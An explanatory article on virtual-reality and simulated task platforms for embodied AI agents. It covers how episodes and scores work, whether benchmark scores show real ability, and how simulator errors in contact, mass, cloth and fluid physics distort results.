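# Virtual reality task platforms for evaluating embodied AI agents: what they measure and what they miss

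## What a virtual task platform is and what a score on it is meant to show

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body, which may be a real robot or a simulated one. A program that moves a robot's arm to fill a glass with water is embodied, but a chatbot that explains how to pour the water is not. Most benchmarks for embodied agents run in simulation because real-robot trials are costly and complicated, according to *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field's datasets and benchmarks. *Aligning Cyber Space with Physical World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds that simulation lets researchers test dangerous situations safely and gives different laboratories a standard test.

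A task platform is a simulator together with scenes, objects, tasks and scoring rules. The simulator computes how the virtual world moves and what the agent's sensors detect in it. Its core is a physics engine, such as MuJoCo or PhysX, which calculates motion and collisions. A benchmark is narrower than a platform. It is a fixed set of tasks and rules that researchers use to compare agents. The tasks might be stacking dishes, pouring water or loading laundry, and the result is nearly always a number. People then take a high score on a kitchen benchmark to mean that the robot can do kitchen work. The main question about these platforms is whether the score justifies that conclusion, which depends on many details of how the score is produced.

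### One episode from start to finish

An episode is one attempt at one task from one starting state. *VRKitchen* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes an early platform simple enough to follow from start to finish. The platform is built on Unreal Engine 4, a commercial game engine, and one of its tasks is to pour water from a full cup into an empty one.

The program loads one of 16 kitchen scenes and places the agent's body, a humanoid avatar, in it. On most current platforms, the agent then receives an instruction in words, but the learning agents in VRKitchen received none and had to discover the task from rewards. They earned these for picking up the full cup and for each bit of water that reached a second, empty cup. The agent receives an observation, an 84-by-84-pixel image from the avatar's point of view, and responds with an action. In VRKitchen, an action is seven numbers: three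 to move the right hand, three to turn it, and one for grip strength. The engine computes what happens next and draws a new image, and this loop repeats about 15 times a second. A success checker, code that reads the simulator's state, tests whether the goal condition holds, which for pouring means that the second cup is more than half full. The episode ends when the condition is met or the agent runs out of steps.

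Once the grip number exceeds 0.1, any object close to the hand attaches to it and the engine switches off physics for that object, so the cup cannot slip. The rule for success also includes no condition about water on the floor.

Researchers score an agent by averaging its results over many episodes. In the simplest case the score is the share of episodes that succeed, but many platforms give partial credit. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a recent platform for robot manipulation, tests trained robot policies, which are functions, usually neural networks, that turn observations into actions. A policy earns up to 100 points for progress through a task's checkpoints and 25 more for finishing everything within a budget of actions, and the total is divided by 125. A policy that passes three of four equally weighted checkpoints within budget in every episode therefore averages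 75/125, or 0.6, without completing any task, whereas a rule that credited only complete success would give it zero.

### Two senses of "virtual reality"

The agent's world is virtual in that a computer generates everything the agent sees and touches. The agent doesn't use a headset, but some platforms also let a person enter the same world with one, which is what most people mean by virtual reality.

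VRKitchen lets a person or an AI program control the same avatar. The person wears an Oculus Rift headset and holds two controllers. The avatar's head and hands follow the person's own, and software fills in a plausible posture for the rest of the body. The AI program controls the avatar through a Python interface. Gao and colleagues wanted people to teach agents by demonstration. They recorded 20 human demonstrations for each of five tool-using tasks, mostly from people with little or no experience of virtual reality who had five minutes to practise. They left training agents on the recordings to later work.

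*VRGym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2019) puts a person and a robot in the same scene at the same time, and simulates liquids and cloth as well as rigid objects. A depth camera tracks the person's body, a headset tracks the head, and a dance pad lets the person walk around. The hands can be tracked in three ways. A hand controller snaps objects to the hand, which makes the grasp firm but the least realistic. A camera that tracks the fingers is cheap but loses them when they hide one another, and a sensor glove gives the finest detail but costs the most. A link to ROS, the software framework on which many real robots run, lets researchers bring in a robot with its usual control programs. In one experiment, a virtual Baxter robot waved back at people and shook hands with them. In another, 20 people made coffee in a virtual kitchen while researchers tested algorithms for predicting what each person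 would reach for next.

Most virtual task platforms still don't use headsets. *A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared nine simulators from 2016 to 2020 and found virtual-reality controls in only two, VRKitchen and ThreeDWorld. Later platforms that let people enter the environment usually do so to record demonstrations or to set a human score for comparison.

Early physics simulation was modest. Of the same nine simulators, only ThreeDWorld went beyond rigid objects, gravity and collisions, and the survey listed no physics features for three. Platforms have since grown in several directions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists RLBench, with 100 manipulation tasks; CALVIN, with long chains of spoken-style instructions; ManiSkill3, which runs many copies of a scene in parallel on graphics processors; and BEHAVIOR-1K, with 1,000 household activities. But a small set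 of simulation suites has become the de facto standard, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), while real-world tests remain specific to each laboratory. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers in March 2026 alone that reported results on one benchmark, LIBERO, which tests whether a robot arm can carry out short written instructions.

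### The kinds of agent that take the test

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy trained on robot data that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. It usually needs training examples similar to the test tasks. Before the second season of the RoboColiseum benchmark, for instance, Yin and colleagues gave each of three VLAs further training on 200 demonstrations per task.

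General vision-language models such as GPT or Claude have no such training. They need a harness, a layer of software that passes them images and carries out their commands. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a harness in which the model receives the current camera views, the state of the robot and a short history of what it has tried, and then specifies where the arm should go and what the gripper should do. *RobotWorld* (2026) also lets the model write a small program that reads the sensors and picks an action at every control step. The model acts again only when the program has stopped. The idea is some years old, and *Real2Gym* (2026) traces it to SayCan, in which a language model chose among skills the robot already had, and to Code as Policies, in which the model wrote the control code.

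Planners choose from a menu of ready-made actions, such as "walk to" and "open", and the platform carries them out. *VirtualEnv* (Swain, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests language models this way, on tasks that include escape-room puzzles. Of the five platforms it compares, three offer only such high-level actions, and the other two also allow direct control of movement. The boundaries between these levels of control are not sharp. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several ways for a model to guide a robot, including predefined commands, target positions, programs and constraints on the motion, and a single system may use more than one. Even "pick up the cup" can mean choosing an object, an arm, a grasp, a stored skill or a target for the motors, as *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out.

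VRKitchen has two versions of carrot cutting. In the tool-using version, the agent steers the hand in small movements and must bring the knife down on the carrot until there are four pieces. In the cooking version, the agent issues a command to use the knife, and a built-in controller moves the hand until the blade reaches its target. A planner that succeeds at the cooking version has shown that it can order the steps (fetch the carrot, put it on the board, use the knife), but not that it can handle a knife. A VLA has to produce the stroke itself, but if its training included hundreds of carrots on boards, it may need very little understanding of why anyone would cut one. A general model that sends target positions falls between the two, because it must judge from an image where the carrot is and which stroke would cut it, but leaves the joint angles to the controller. All three can end up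 with four pieces of carrot and pass the success check.

The level of control made a large difference to Gao and colleagues' results. With ready-made actions, their best learning algorithm found a near-perfect way to make juice in under 1,000 episodes, and one algorithm mastered stew after about 3,000, though none managed the longer sandwich task. With direct control of the hand, agents rarely succeeded at most of the five tool tasks in 10,000 episodes.

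Current systems show a similar split. In the second season of RoboColiseum, Yin and colleagues rank general models and VLAs on separate leaderboards, with scores out of 100. On precision tasks, such as putting a straw into a cup or plugging in a network cable, the best general model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 33.04 and the best VLA scored 4.60. On dexterous tasks, in which a robot with fingered hands uses scissors or stacks bowls, the best general model scored 5.19 and the VLA π0.5 scored 16.79. Yin and colleagues warn that the comparison is not controlled, since the systems differ in training, in the tasks covered and in how the platform counts their use of resources. They also evaluate the model and its harness together, so a score for "Claude" applies to Claude with one particular set of tools.

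*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a study of 204 trials in which a general model with no robot training controlled a two-armed robot through 11 low-level commands. The model handled new layouts, long tasks and open-ended instructions well, but it handled physical contact poorly. This fits the dexterity scores better than the precision scores, since plugging in a cable also involves contact. Nobody seems to have explained the difference yet.

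### From a score to an ability

Psychologists faced this problem long before roboticists did, because they also wanted to use scores on artificial tasks to draw conclusions about the people who took them. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes several meanings of test validity, two of which matter most here.

Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict something outside the test. To measure it, an investigator gives people the test, later measures the outcome in the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. For example, an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks will still use a block test if it predicts something he does care about. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems by asking whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. For embodied agents,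 the outcome to predict is performance on real robots.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It becomes an issue when no single outcome is enough to define the ability, as with "can handle objects in a kitchen". Cronbach and Meehl give the example of coaching a pupil for a test of intellectual functioning. The test is still a valid measure if coaching improves the pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but a poor one if only the score rises. The same check would apply to a robot policy whose developers have spent a year tuning it to one benchmark.

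All this applies to simulated robot benchmarks too, even when the task, such as pouring water, is one people want robots to do. Cronbach and Meehl allow that the tested behaviour in a work sample may be an end in itself. But a simulated pour is not a sample of the work, because it produces no water to drink. It is of interest only for what it indicates about other pours.

How to establish construct validity remains in dispute. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends the 1955 approach, which looks for the pattern of correlations that a theory of the ability would predict, against a later causal account that requires the ability to exist as a real thing inside the system. There is a more practical way in, which does not require anyone to settle what an ability is. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*,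 proposed to treat the interpretation of a score as an argument, to write out its assumptions, and to collect evidence on each, above all on the doubtful ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry this over to machine learning and put it in one line:

M ∧ A → I

Here M is the measurement, A the assumptions, and I the inference to be drawn. The score alone is never enough to establish I. Kane compares this kind of reasoning to a bridge with several spans, where one failing span can bring down the bridge even if the others hold.

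For the step from "this agent scored well here" to "this agent can do such things", the assumptions come to seven:

1. **The physics is right where it matters.** Simulated objects behave like real ones in whatever respects decide success. A cup that cannot slip does no harm in a test of planning, but it ruins a test of grip.
2. **The verdict is right.** When the checker reports a success, the agent has carried out the instruction, and when it reports a failure, the agent has not.
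3. **The variation covers the range claimed.** "Can pour" implies other cups, other kitchens and other wordings of the request, so the episodes have to sample them.
4. **The score cannot be had without the ability.** Jiang and colleagues make this a condition for any use of a benchmark as evidence: every policy that reaches the score must have the capability.
5. **The gap between agents is not chance.** Two general models scored 18.96 and 18.94 on RoboColiseum's whole-body tasks, and Yin and colleagues rightly decline to call one of them better.
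6. **Simulated results hold on real robots.** This is predictive validity, and only trials on hardware can test it.
7. **What is left out does not matter.** If the virtual kitchen contains no people, for example, then a good score supports a claim about real kitchens only to the extent that people in the room would make no difference.

The premises are not independent. If scores on a platform reliably forecast results on real robots, a buyer might not need to worry about how it simulates water, but only for the robots and tasks on which somebody has checked the forecast. Cronbach and Meehl noted that people who use tests mostly need predictions about new situations, where no correlation is available, so they have to rely on an idea of what the test measures. A buyer interested in a task that nobody has tried on hardware therefore still has to consider the physics, the checker and the range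 of variation.

An agent may still be capable even if a premise fails. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a written driving test that candidates can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing such a test is no evidence of driving ability, though many who pass may drive well.

A failed premise narrows the claim that a score can support. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, for years the standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order hardly changed. The scores therefore didn't establish a model's error rate on photographs in general, but they did show which models were better, which was enough for tracking progress in the field. Someone about to put a robot in a kitchen needs more than a ranking, because even the highest-ranked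 agent may drop a cup.

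## How rigid objects and contact are simulated, and where the simulation errs

Success in most virtual kitchen tasks depends on contact, such as fingers closing on a cup or one bowl settling into another, so the physics has to simulate contact accurately. Most benchmarks treat these objects as rigid bodies, which never bend or dent. Three numbers describe a rigid body's position and three more describe its orientation, so its motion through empty space is easy to compute. Contact is much harder to compute, and researchers have found contact errors that changed scores.

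### One physics step

A physics engine moves the simulated world forward in short time steps. At each step, it computes the next state from the objects' current state and any inputs, such as motor torques from a policy (NVIDIA, *Physics Simulation Fundamentals*). A step lasts 4 milliseconds in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, and 2 milliseconds in LIBERO (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*). Policies act less often. In Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO tests, each action covered 25 physics steps.

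Suppose a step lasts h seconds and a total force F acts on an object with mass m, position x and velocity v. The engine computes a new velocity and uses it to compute a new position:

v′ = v + h·F/m

x′ = x + h·v′

Rotation follows the same pattern, with torque in place of force. Gravity and the motors supply the part of F that is simple to calculate. The rest comes from contacts, which the engine must find before it can calculate their forces.

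Collision detection finds the contacts between objects. For each pair of nearby objects, the engine computes the gap between their surfaces, which is negative if the objects overlap, and the direction in which they would push each other apart. Distances are quickest to compute between convex shapes, which have no hollows, so developers build a hollow object from many convex pieces. RoboTwin's basket has 54 convex pieces, and the can that goes into it has 22.

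The contact force must then satisfy the non-penetration condition. If g is the gap and N is the force with which the surfaces press on each other, then

g ≥ 0, N ≥ 0, g·N = 0

The last equation means that the gap and the force are never both positive. A table exerts no force on a cup held 1 mm above it. When the cup stands on the table, the gap is zero and the table pushes up with a force equal to the cup's weight.

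Friction acts along the surface. Coulomb's law limits the friction force T to a fixed multiple of the pressing force:

|T| ≤ μN

The coefficient μ depends on the two materials. Below the limit the surfaces stick, and at the limit they slide.

These conditions have to hold at every contact at once. In a stack of bowls, the force under the bottom bowl depends on the forces above it, so the engine cannot solve for the contacts one by one. Instead, the engine's solver starts from a guess and improves it over a number of rounds, usually stopping before the conditions hold exactly. Small overlaps between objects remain, and engines remove them in different ways. PhysX treats contact as hard and pushes overlapping objects apart within a single step, up to a maximum speed that the developer can set. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and spreads the correction over several steps.

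### Grip strength and step length

A robot holds a 0.2 kg cube between two fingers. Gravity pulls the cube down with 0.2 × 9.81 = 1.96 newtons (N), and friction at the two fingers has to balance that. Each finger can supply at most μN, so the grip holds if

2μN ≥ 1.96

Each finger has to press with at least 1.96 N when μ = 0.5, but only 0.98 N when μ = 1. If the robot presses with 1.5 N, friction can supply up to 3 N when μ = 1, and the cube stays put. When μ = 0.5, friction can supply only 1.5 N, so the cube slides out of the fingers, accelerating at about 2.3 metres per second squared. The policy therefore fails at the lower μ even though it does exactly the same thing in both cases.

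Nobody can measure the friction coefficient μ for every pair of materials in a virtual house, so developers often choose one value. *A Billion Ways to Grasp* (2019), a study of simulated grasps, assumed a μ of 1.0 between the gripper's rubber pads and every object. The study offers evidence that its results carry over to real grippers, but a test that uses a single value cannot show whether a robot would adjust its grip for a slippery object.

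A long time step can also let a fast object pass through a thin one. A marble moving at 2 metres per second travels 3.3 cm in a step of 1/60 second. If the marble is 1 cm across and heading for a board 1 cm thick, the two overlap only while the marble's centre is within a 2 cm stretch, which a 3.3 cm jump can skip. The marble is then in front of the board at one step and behind it at the next, and an engine that checks for overlaps only at the steps finds no collision. With RoboTwin's 4-millisecond step, the marble moves 0.8 cm at a time and cannot skip the board. Many engines can also check the whole path between two steps, but both remedies take more computing time.

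### What assisted grasping removes

Grasping is so hard to simulate that many platforms avoid doing so. VRKitchen's non-slip cup is an early example of assisted grasping. *iGibson 2.0* (2021), a household simulator that people can enter with a headset, has a stricter version, which adds a joint between hand and object if the object is inside the hand, close to the palm and under pressure from the hand. It then turns off collisions between the two to keep the simulation stable. The joint breaks when the person presses the trigger less than halfway or when the object's centre of mass moves too far from the palm, a limit that stops people from lifting a watermelon with one hand.

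With such a joint in place, friction and grip strength no longer matter. The agent still has to find the object, reach it and choose the right moment to pick it up.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this assistance in *BEHAVIOR-1K*. They trained agents to choose among ready-made actions, such as "pick" and "place", in three household activities. The "pick" action rigidly attached an object to the hand once all the fingers touched it. With this help, and with the arm moving through its full path, the agents succeeded in 46% of attempts at storing decorations, 36% at collecting rubbish and 73% at cleaning a table. When they had to grasp objects fully physically, their success rate fell to zero in all three activities.

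The agents had trained with the assistance, and Li and colleagues regard a physical "pick" action for arbitrary objects as an unsolved research problem. The zeros therefore reflect the ready-made action at least as much as the agents' choices. Still, grasping caused around 40% of the failures in rubbish collection on a real robot, and none in simulation, where the assistance made grasping failures impossible.

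Simulated objects sometimes stick to the gripper by accident. Zhou and colleagues looked for this on RoboLab, a benchmark built on PhysX, by flagging episodes in which an object kept moving with the fingers after the gripper had opened. They flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes and checked 20 of those by eye. In 10 of the 20, the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it. One electric drill hung from a single finger past the edge of the table.

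### One constant in PhysX

The same study contains the clearest case of an engine error that changed benchmark results. Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a program that attaches to a benchmark's evaluation script and records every physics step. It flags an object when a contact sets it moving faster than the robot's touch or gravity can explain. For example, a can that drops 5 cm reaches about 1 metre per second, so SimuGuard flags it only if it exceeds 1.5 times that speed.

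SimuGuard can also replay a recorded episode exactly, then change one physical setting to see whether the outcome changes. It must start each replay from the beginning because PhysX cannot reliably resume from a saved state in which objects are touching. NVIDIA lists this problem in its *Known Physics Limitations*.

In one RoboTwin episode, the LingBot-VA policy placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

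Zhou and colleagues traced such ejections to the way PhysX measures the distance between two convex pieces. The engine uses a standard algorithm called GJK, which closes in on the nearest points by way of small triangles and discards any triangle too thin to be useful. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, discards a triangle with corners a, b and c if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. The left side equals four times the square of the triangle's area. The constant on the right, about 0.00000012, looks tiny, but the left side shrinks with the fourth power of length. A right triangle whose two short sides measure 1.8 cm already falls below the limit, and the thin wall of a basket consists of pieces about that small. The search then stops early with the wrong points, and the engine computes a deep overlap between objects that aren't touching.

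PhysX computed a median overlap of 21.5 mm across 99 ejections in the can-and-basket task. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced in detail, the pieces were actually a median of 15 mm apart. Removing 21.5 mm of overlap in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second, close to the typical jump in speed they recorded.

A later release, PhysX 5.4.0, uses a limit of 2⁻⁴⁶ instead, which applies to right triangles only when their short sides are under about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues changed only this constant in a copy of RoboTwin's engine, then recomputed 20 false contacts and four real ones. All 20 false contacts disappeared, and the four real contacts kept their depth.

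They reran policies in the repaired engine on five tasks that involve baskets or stacked bowls. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the released engine, and HyVLA rose from 269 to 290 successes in 300 episodes. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's result hardly changed, going from 721 successes in 780 episodes to 719. The error therefore mainly affected tasks with thin-walled containers.

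An ejection does not always make the policy fail, since the can may fall back into the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed LingBot-VA's recorded actions on the five tasks. They kept the old constant but stopped the engine from pushing the ejected object out faster than 1 metre per second. With this limit, 21 of the 40 failures with an ejection became successes, and 10 of the 19 successes with an ejection became failures. The bug also affected which scenes were in the test, because RoboTwin uses a scene only if its own scripted robot can complete the task there. In the can-and-basket task, an ejection occurred in 16 of the 22 scenes that RoboTwin skipped.

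An engine's design partly determines how violently it reacts to an overlap. Zhou and colleagues started the same can at 300 positions in the basket, nearly all with a real overlap of at least 5 mm. PhysX threw the can out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%, though a stiffer contact setting raised MuJoCo's rate to 42%. In a separate test, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and PhysX shot the light cube away at 63 metres per second. The new constant made no difference there because the overlap was real.

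The detector's flags need human review. Five robotics engineers agreed that 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can-and-basket task showed implausible motion. But on RoboLab and another benchmark, RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the flags were correct, and Zhou and colleagues corrected those scores by human review. They also found false contacts on RoboDojo that the constant does not explain.

### Hammers that weigh one gram

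A physics engine can solve every equation correctly and still give the wrong result if an object's mass is wrong. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found that RoboTwin's code uses a default mass of 10 grams in more than 60% of the places where it creates a movable object. The hammer in one task weighs 1 gram, whereas a real one weighs about 600. LIBERO and RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, compute most objects' masses from their volume, assuming a density of 100 kilograms per cubic metre, a tenth that of water. A dinner plate in LIBERO therefore weighs 11.5 grams instead of about 150.

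By the condition for holding the cube, with μ = 0.5, each finger must press with about 0.1 N to hold a 10-gram fan and 5.9 N to hold a 600-gram fan. Chen and colleagues show a grasp near the edge of a fan that holds when the fan's mass is 10 grams, but at 600 grams the fan slips and falls.

Chen and colleagues were studying ways to make a vision-language-action model (VLA) respond faster by approximating some of its calculations. These shortcuts add no new ability, yet the faster versions sometimes scored higher than the original policy. The researchers corrected the masses and ran the tests again. DP-Cache, which reuses earlier results, appears in a fast and a slow setting, and ProbeFlow reduces the number of calculation steps. The scores are success rates in percent, before and after the correction.

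| Task | Mass in grams | Original policy | DP-Cache, fast | DP-Cache, slow | ProbeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a fan | 10 → 600 | 40 → 38 | 61 → 33 | 51 → 38 | 59 → 34 |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 1 → 600 | 79 → 27 | 87 → 19 | 82 → 19 | 86 → 22 |
| Stack three blocks | 10 → 50 | 26 → 34 | 26 → 31 | 18 → 26 | 28 → 31 |
| Put a mug in a microwave | 31 → 300 | 94 → 60 | 98 → 56 | 94 → 52 | 98 → 50 |
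| Push a plate | 12 → 150 | 100 → 86 | 100 → 90 | 100 → 80 | 100 → 88 |

Some of the drop probably comes from the change in weight itself, because the policies had learned from demonstrations with the light objects. The fan task supports this, since further training on 100 demonstrations with the heavy fan raised the original policy from 38% to 53% and the fast version of DP-Cache from 33% to 45%. The drop therefore shows that the high scores before the correction depended on objects that weigh almost nothing, not that the tasks are too hard for these policies.

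Making objects heavier can make a task easier, as it did for stacking blocks. In the can-and-basket task, LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 74% to 96% when Zhou and colleagues increased the can's mass from 10 to 100 grams without correcting the faulty constant. This may be partly because the heavier can travels less far when the engine ejects it.

### Whether errors cancel out when all agents share them

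One could argue that the physics need not be exact, because a benchmark exists to compare agents and every agent faces the same errors. ImageNet offers some support for this, since models ranked in nearly the same order on the rebuilt test set as on the original.

Some physics errors are harmless. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting positions, objects begin partly inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushes them out, and they come to rest before the policy acts. Zhou and colleagues found that the vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of episodes that began this way and 94.8% of the others.

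The false contacts in PhysX are a harder case. Suppose a policy places the object correctly with probability p, and the engine then throws it out with probability e. The policy's score is

p(1 − e)

A contact error in the simulator can make a fraction e of otherwise successful attempts fail. If e is the same for every policy, the policies keep their order, but the gaps between their scores shrink. With e = 0.1, policies that would score 90% and 60% without the error score 81% and 54%. The better policy loses more points because it reaches the faulty contact more often. But e may depend on where a policy tends to put the object, and then the order can change.

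Zhou and colleagues report that HyVLA ranked first of five policies in the released engine but fourth in the repaired one, where the order matched that on a real robot. The evidence for this change is thin. HyVLA's fourth place rests on 94 successes in 100 episodes, against 95 for the policy just above it. Over all 300 of its episodes in the repaired engine, HyVLA succeeded in 96.7%, which would put it third. In the released engine, ejections occurred in 13% of HyVLA's episodes and 12% of LingBot-VA's, so the error affected these two policies about equally. On RoboDojo, correcting for ejections did not change the order of the eight models. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, likewise found that repairing faulty success checks left overall rankings unchanged, even though individual defects affected some policies much more than others.

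The reply therefore holds up fairly well for rankings despite the false contacts, but it does not hold for the scores themselves. LingBot-VA's failure rate on the container tasks fell from 11% of episodes in the released engine to 2% after the repair.

The wrong masses changed even the rankings of the policies. Correcting the fan's mass lowered the original policy's score by 2 points and that of the fast version of DP-Cache by 28, so the original policy went from 21 points behind to 5 points ahead. In the hammer task, the original policy went from last to first. A likely reason is that a policy can succeed with a nearly weightless object despite a poor grip or a jerky movement, and some policies make these errors more often than others. In another task, Chen and colleagues found that the movement commands from ProbeFlow were about twice as jerky as those from the original policy.

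Of the three errors, assisted grasping makes agents hardest to compare, even though it applies to all of them equally. Once the simulator attaches the cup to the hand, an agent with a firm, well-placed grip gets the same result as one that would otherwise drop it.

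## How fluids, cloth and changes such as cooking are simulated

A simulator can specify a rigid cup's position and orientation with six numbers, but water and towels have no fixed shape, so they take more to describe. Li and colleagues report that over half of the household activities in BEHAVIOR-1K could not run without liquids, cloth and other soft objects. Simulators approximate these materials more coarsely than rigid ones, and they handle some changes, such as cooking, with simple rules instead of physics.

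### Particles and constraints

Many platforms represent liquids and cloth as particles, points that each have a mass, a position and a velocity. Liquid particles can slide past one another, and the engine stops them from crowding together so that the liquid keeps its volume. Cloth particles sit at the corners of a mesh of small triangles, and each one keeps the same neighbours.

A common way to move the particles is position-based dynamics (PBD). In each time step, the engine first moves every particle to where gravity and its current velocity would carry it. It then shifts the particles to satisfy a list of constraints, such as a set distance between neighbouring cloth particles. Finally, it calculates each particle's new velocity from its change in position over the step.

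For two cloth particles at positions x₁ and x₂ with a rest length L between them, the constraint is

C = |x₁ − x₂| − L = 0

If the cloth has stretched, C is positive and the engine has to reduce it. The gradient ∇ᵢC is the direction in which moving particle i would increase C fastest. Here it points straight away from the other particle and has length 1. Each particle moves back along its gradient in proportion to its inverse mass, wᵢ = 1/mᵢ:

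Δxᵢ = −wᵢ · C / (w₁ + w₂) · ∇ᵢC

Suppose two particles of equal mass are 12 cm apart and their rest length is 10 cm. Then C is 2 cm, and each particle moves 1 cm towards the other. If one particle were three times as heavy, it would move 0.5 cm and the lighter one 1.5 cm. An engine can pin a particle by setting its inverse mass to zero, and the other particle then moves the full 2 cm.

A liquid simulated as particles can be measured by counting them. If the particles are 5 mm apart, each represents a 5 mm cube of liquid, or 0.125 ml. So 100 ml of water is about 800 particles, and "80% in the cup" means that 640 of them are inside it. Halving the spacing makes the liquid finer but takes 6,400 particles. A drop from a tap is about 0.05 ml, less than half the volume of one particle at 5 mm spacing, so water simulated at that spacing cannot drip realistically or leave a thin film in a jug.

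### Stiffness that depends on the settings

A cloth has thousands of constraints, and position-based dynamics (PBD) corrects them one after another. Each correction disturbs the next, because a particle moved 1 cm towards its left neighbour is now 1 cm further from its right neighbour. The engine therefore goes through the whole list several times. If it stops early, the cloth stays stretched and behaves like rubber, while more passes make it stiffer.

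Developers who want a stretchy material can apply only part of each correction, but the result still depends on the number of rounds. With half-corrections, the 2 cm stretch in the example shrinks to 1 cm after one round, 0.5 cm after two and 0.25 cm after three. The result also depends on the time step, because halving it doubles the number of rounds in each simulated second. *Position-Based Nonlinear Gauss-Seidel for Quasistatic Hyperelasticity* (2023) describes a test in which a soft bar clamped at one end should have sagged under gravity, but PBD made it rigid as the number of rounds grew.

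An extended version, XPBD, gives each constraint a compliance α, which is the inverse of a physical stiffness. *Scene-Level Heterogeneous Physics Simulation with 3D Gaussian Splats* (2026) uses this version for cloth, soft bodies and liquids. The engine divides α by the square of the time step to get α̃, and keeps a running total λ of the corrections it has already made. For the two cloth particles, each round adds

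Δλ = (−C − α̃λ) / (w₁ + w₂ + α̃)

and moves each particle by wᵢ · Δλ along its gradient. Take w₁ = w₂ = 1 and α̃ = 2. In the first round, Δλ = −2/4 = −0.5, so each particle moves 0.5 cm inwards and the distance falls to 11 cm. In the second round C = 1 and λ = −0.5, so the numerator is −1 + 1 = 0 and nothing moves. This pair stays 1 cm too long however many rounds follow, as a spring under load would.

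XPBD only partly solves the problem, because constraints in a mesh still interfere with one another. In the 2023 study's test with a block of 4,100 particles, XPBD's error stopped shrinking before the simulation reached the exact solution. If two laboratories test their robots on the same simulated T-shirt but use different step lengths, the cloth may therefore behave differently.

### Finite elements and material points

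The finite-element method (FEM) treats cloth as a continuous sheet, which it divides into triangles, and a soft solid as a body divided into small blocks. It can use stiffness values from laboratory tests of the material. Löschner, Jeske and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Methods for Multiphysics Phenomena in Visual Computing*, describe a widely used way to compute each step, which is to find the positions x that minimise

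Σ m(x − x̃)² / 2h² + elastic energy

Here h is the time step and x̃ is where a point would end up if it kept its current velocity. The first term keeps the cloth close to x̃, and the second resists stretching and bending.

The material-point method (MPM) suits substances that squash, split and merge, such as dough. Particles carry the material's mass and deformation. At each step, the engine transfers these to a grid, computes the forces there, and uses them to move the particles.

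FEM is traditionally the accurate but slow choice. *FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a two-armed robot on handling T-shirts, silk and bags, and puts the speed difference at about tenfold for the most rigorous solvers. In its timings, one step of a T-shirt with 9,371 particles took 5.3 milliseconds with PBD in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and 35.9 milliseconds with a solver in the Genesis engine that prevents surfaces from intersecting. Newer solvers have largely closed this gap. The one in *FabricBench* takes 4.8 milliseconds, and *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports an FEM simulator that ran 3 to 7 times as fast as Isaac Sim. Both teams include staff of Style3D, a cloth-simulation company, and both timed their own software.

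A more principled simulation method isn't always more accurate. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used motion-capture cameras to record real objects, 20 times per experiment, and rebuilt the experiments in Isaac Sim, Genesis and the open-source engine Newton. They entered the measured properties of each material and left all other settings at their defaults. The table gives each simulator's error divided by the typical difference between one real trial and the average of the real trials, so a value of 1 means the simulation was about as close as a repeat of the real experiment.

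| Test | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Satin: method* | FEM | PBD | Vertex block descent |
| Stretching | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Bending | 7.94 | 11.73 | 19.90 |
| Flinging | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| *Soft foam: method* | FEM | MPM (explicit) | MPM (implicit) |
| Stretching | 16.15 | 10.05 | 15.46 |
| Shearing | 26.13 | 15.26 | 26.57 |
| Twisting | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |
| Bending | 10.71 | 14.43 | 10.37 |

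Isaac Sim's FEM cloth was the best or joint best in the slow tests but by far the worst in the fling, where PBD had about a fifteenth of its error. Tuning might have helped, but many benchmark developers also start from the default settings. The errors are best compared within a row because they depend on how repeatable each real experiment was. For example, the real satin flings were almost identical by this measure, which makes any simulation error look large.

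Every method's simulation of the foam was far from reality. Wang and colleagues also had to simulate foam at 900 steps per second, five times the rate for cloth, to keep the simulations from breaking down.

### Measured gaps between simulated and real cloth

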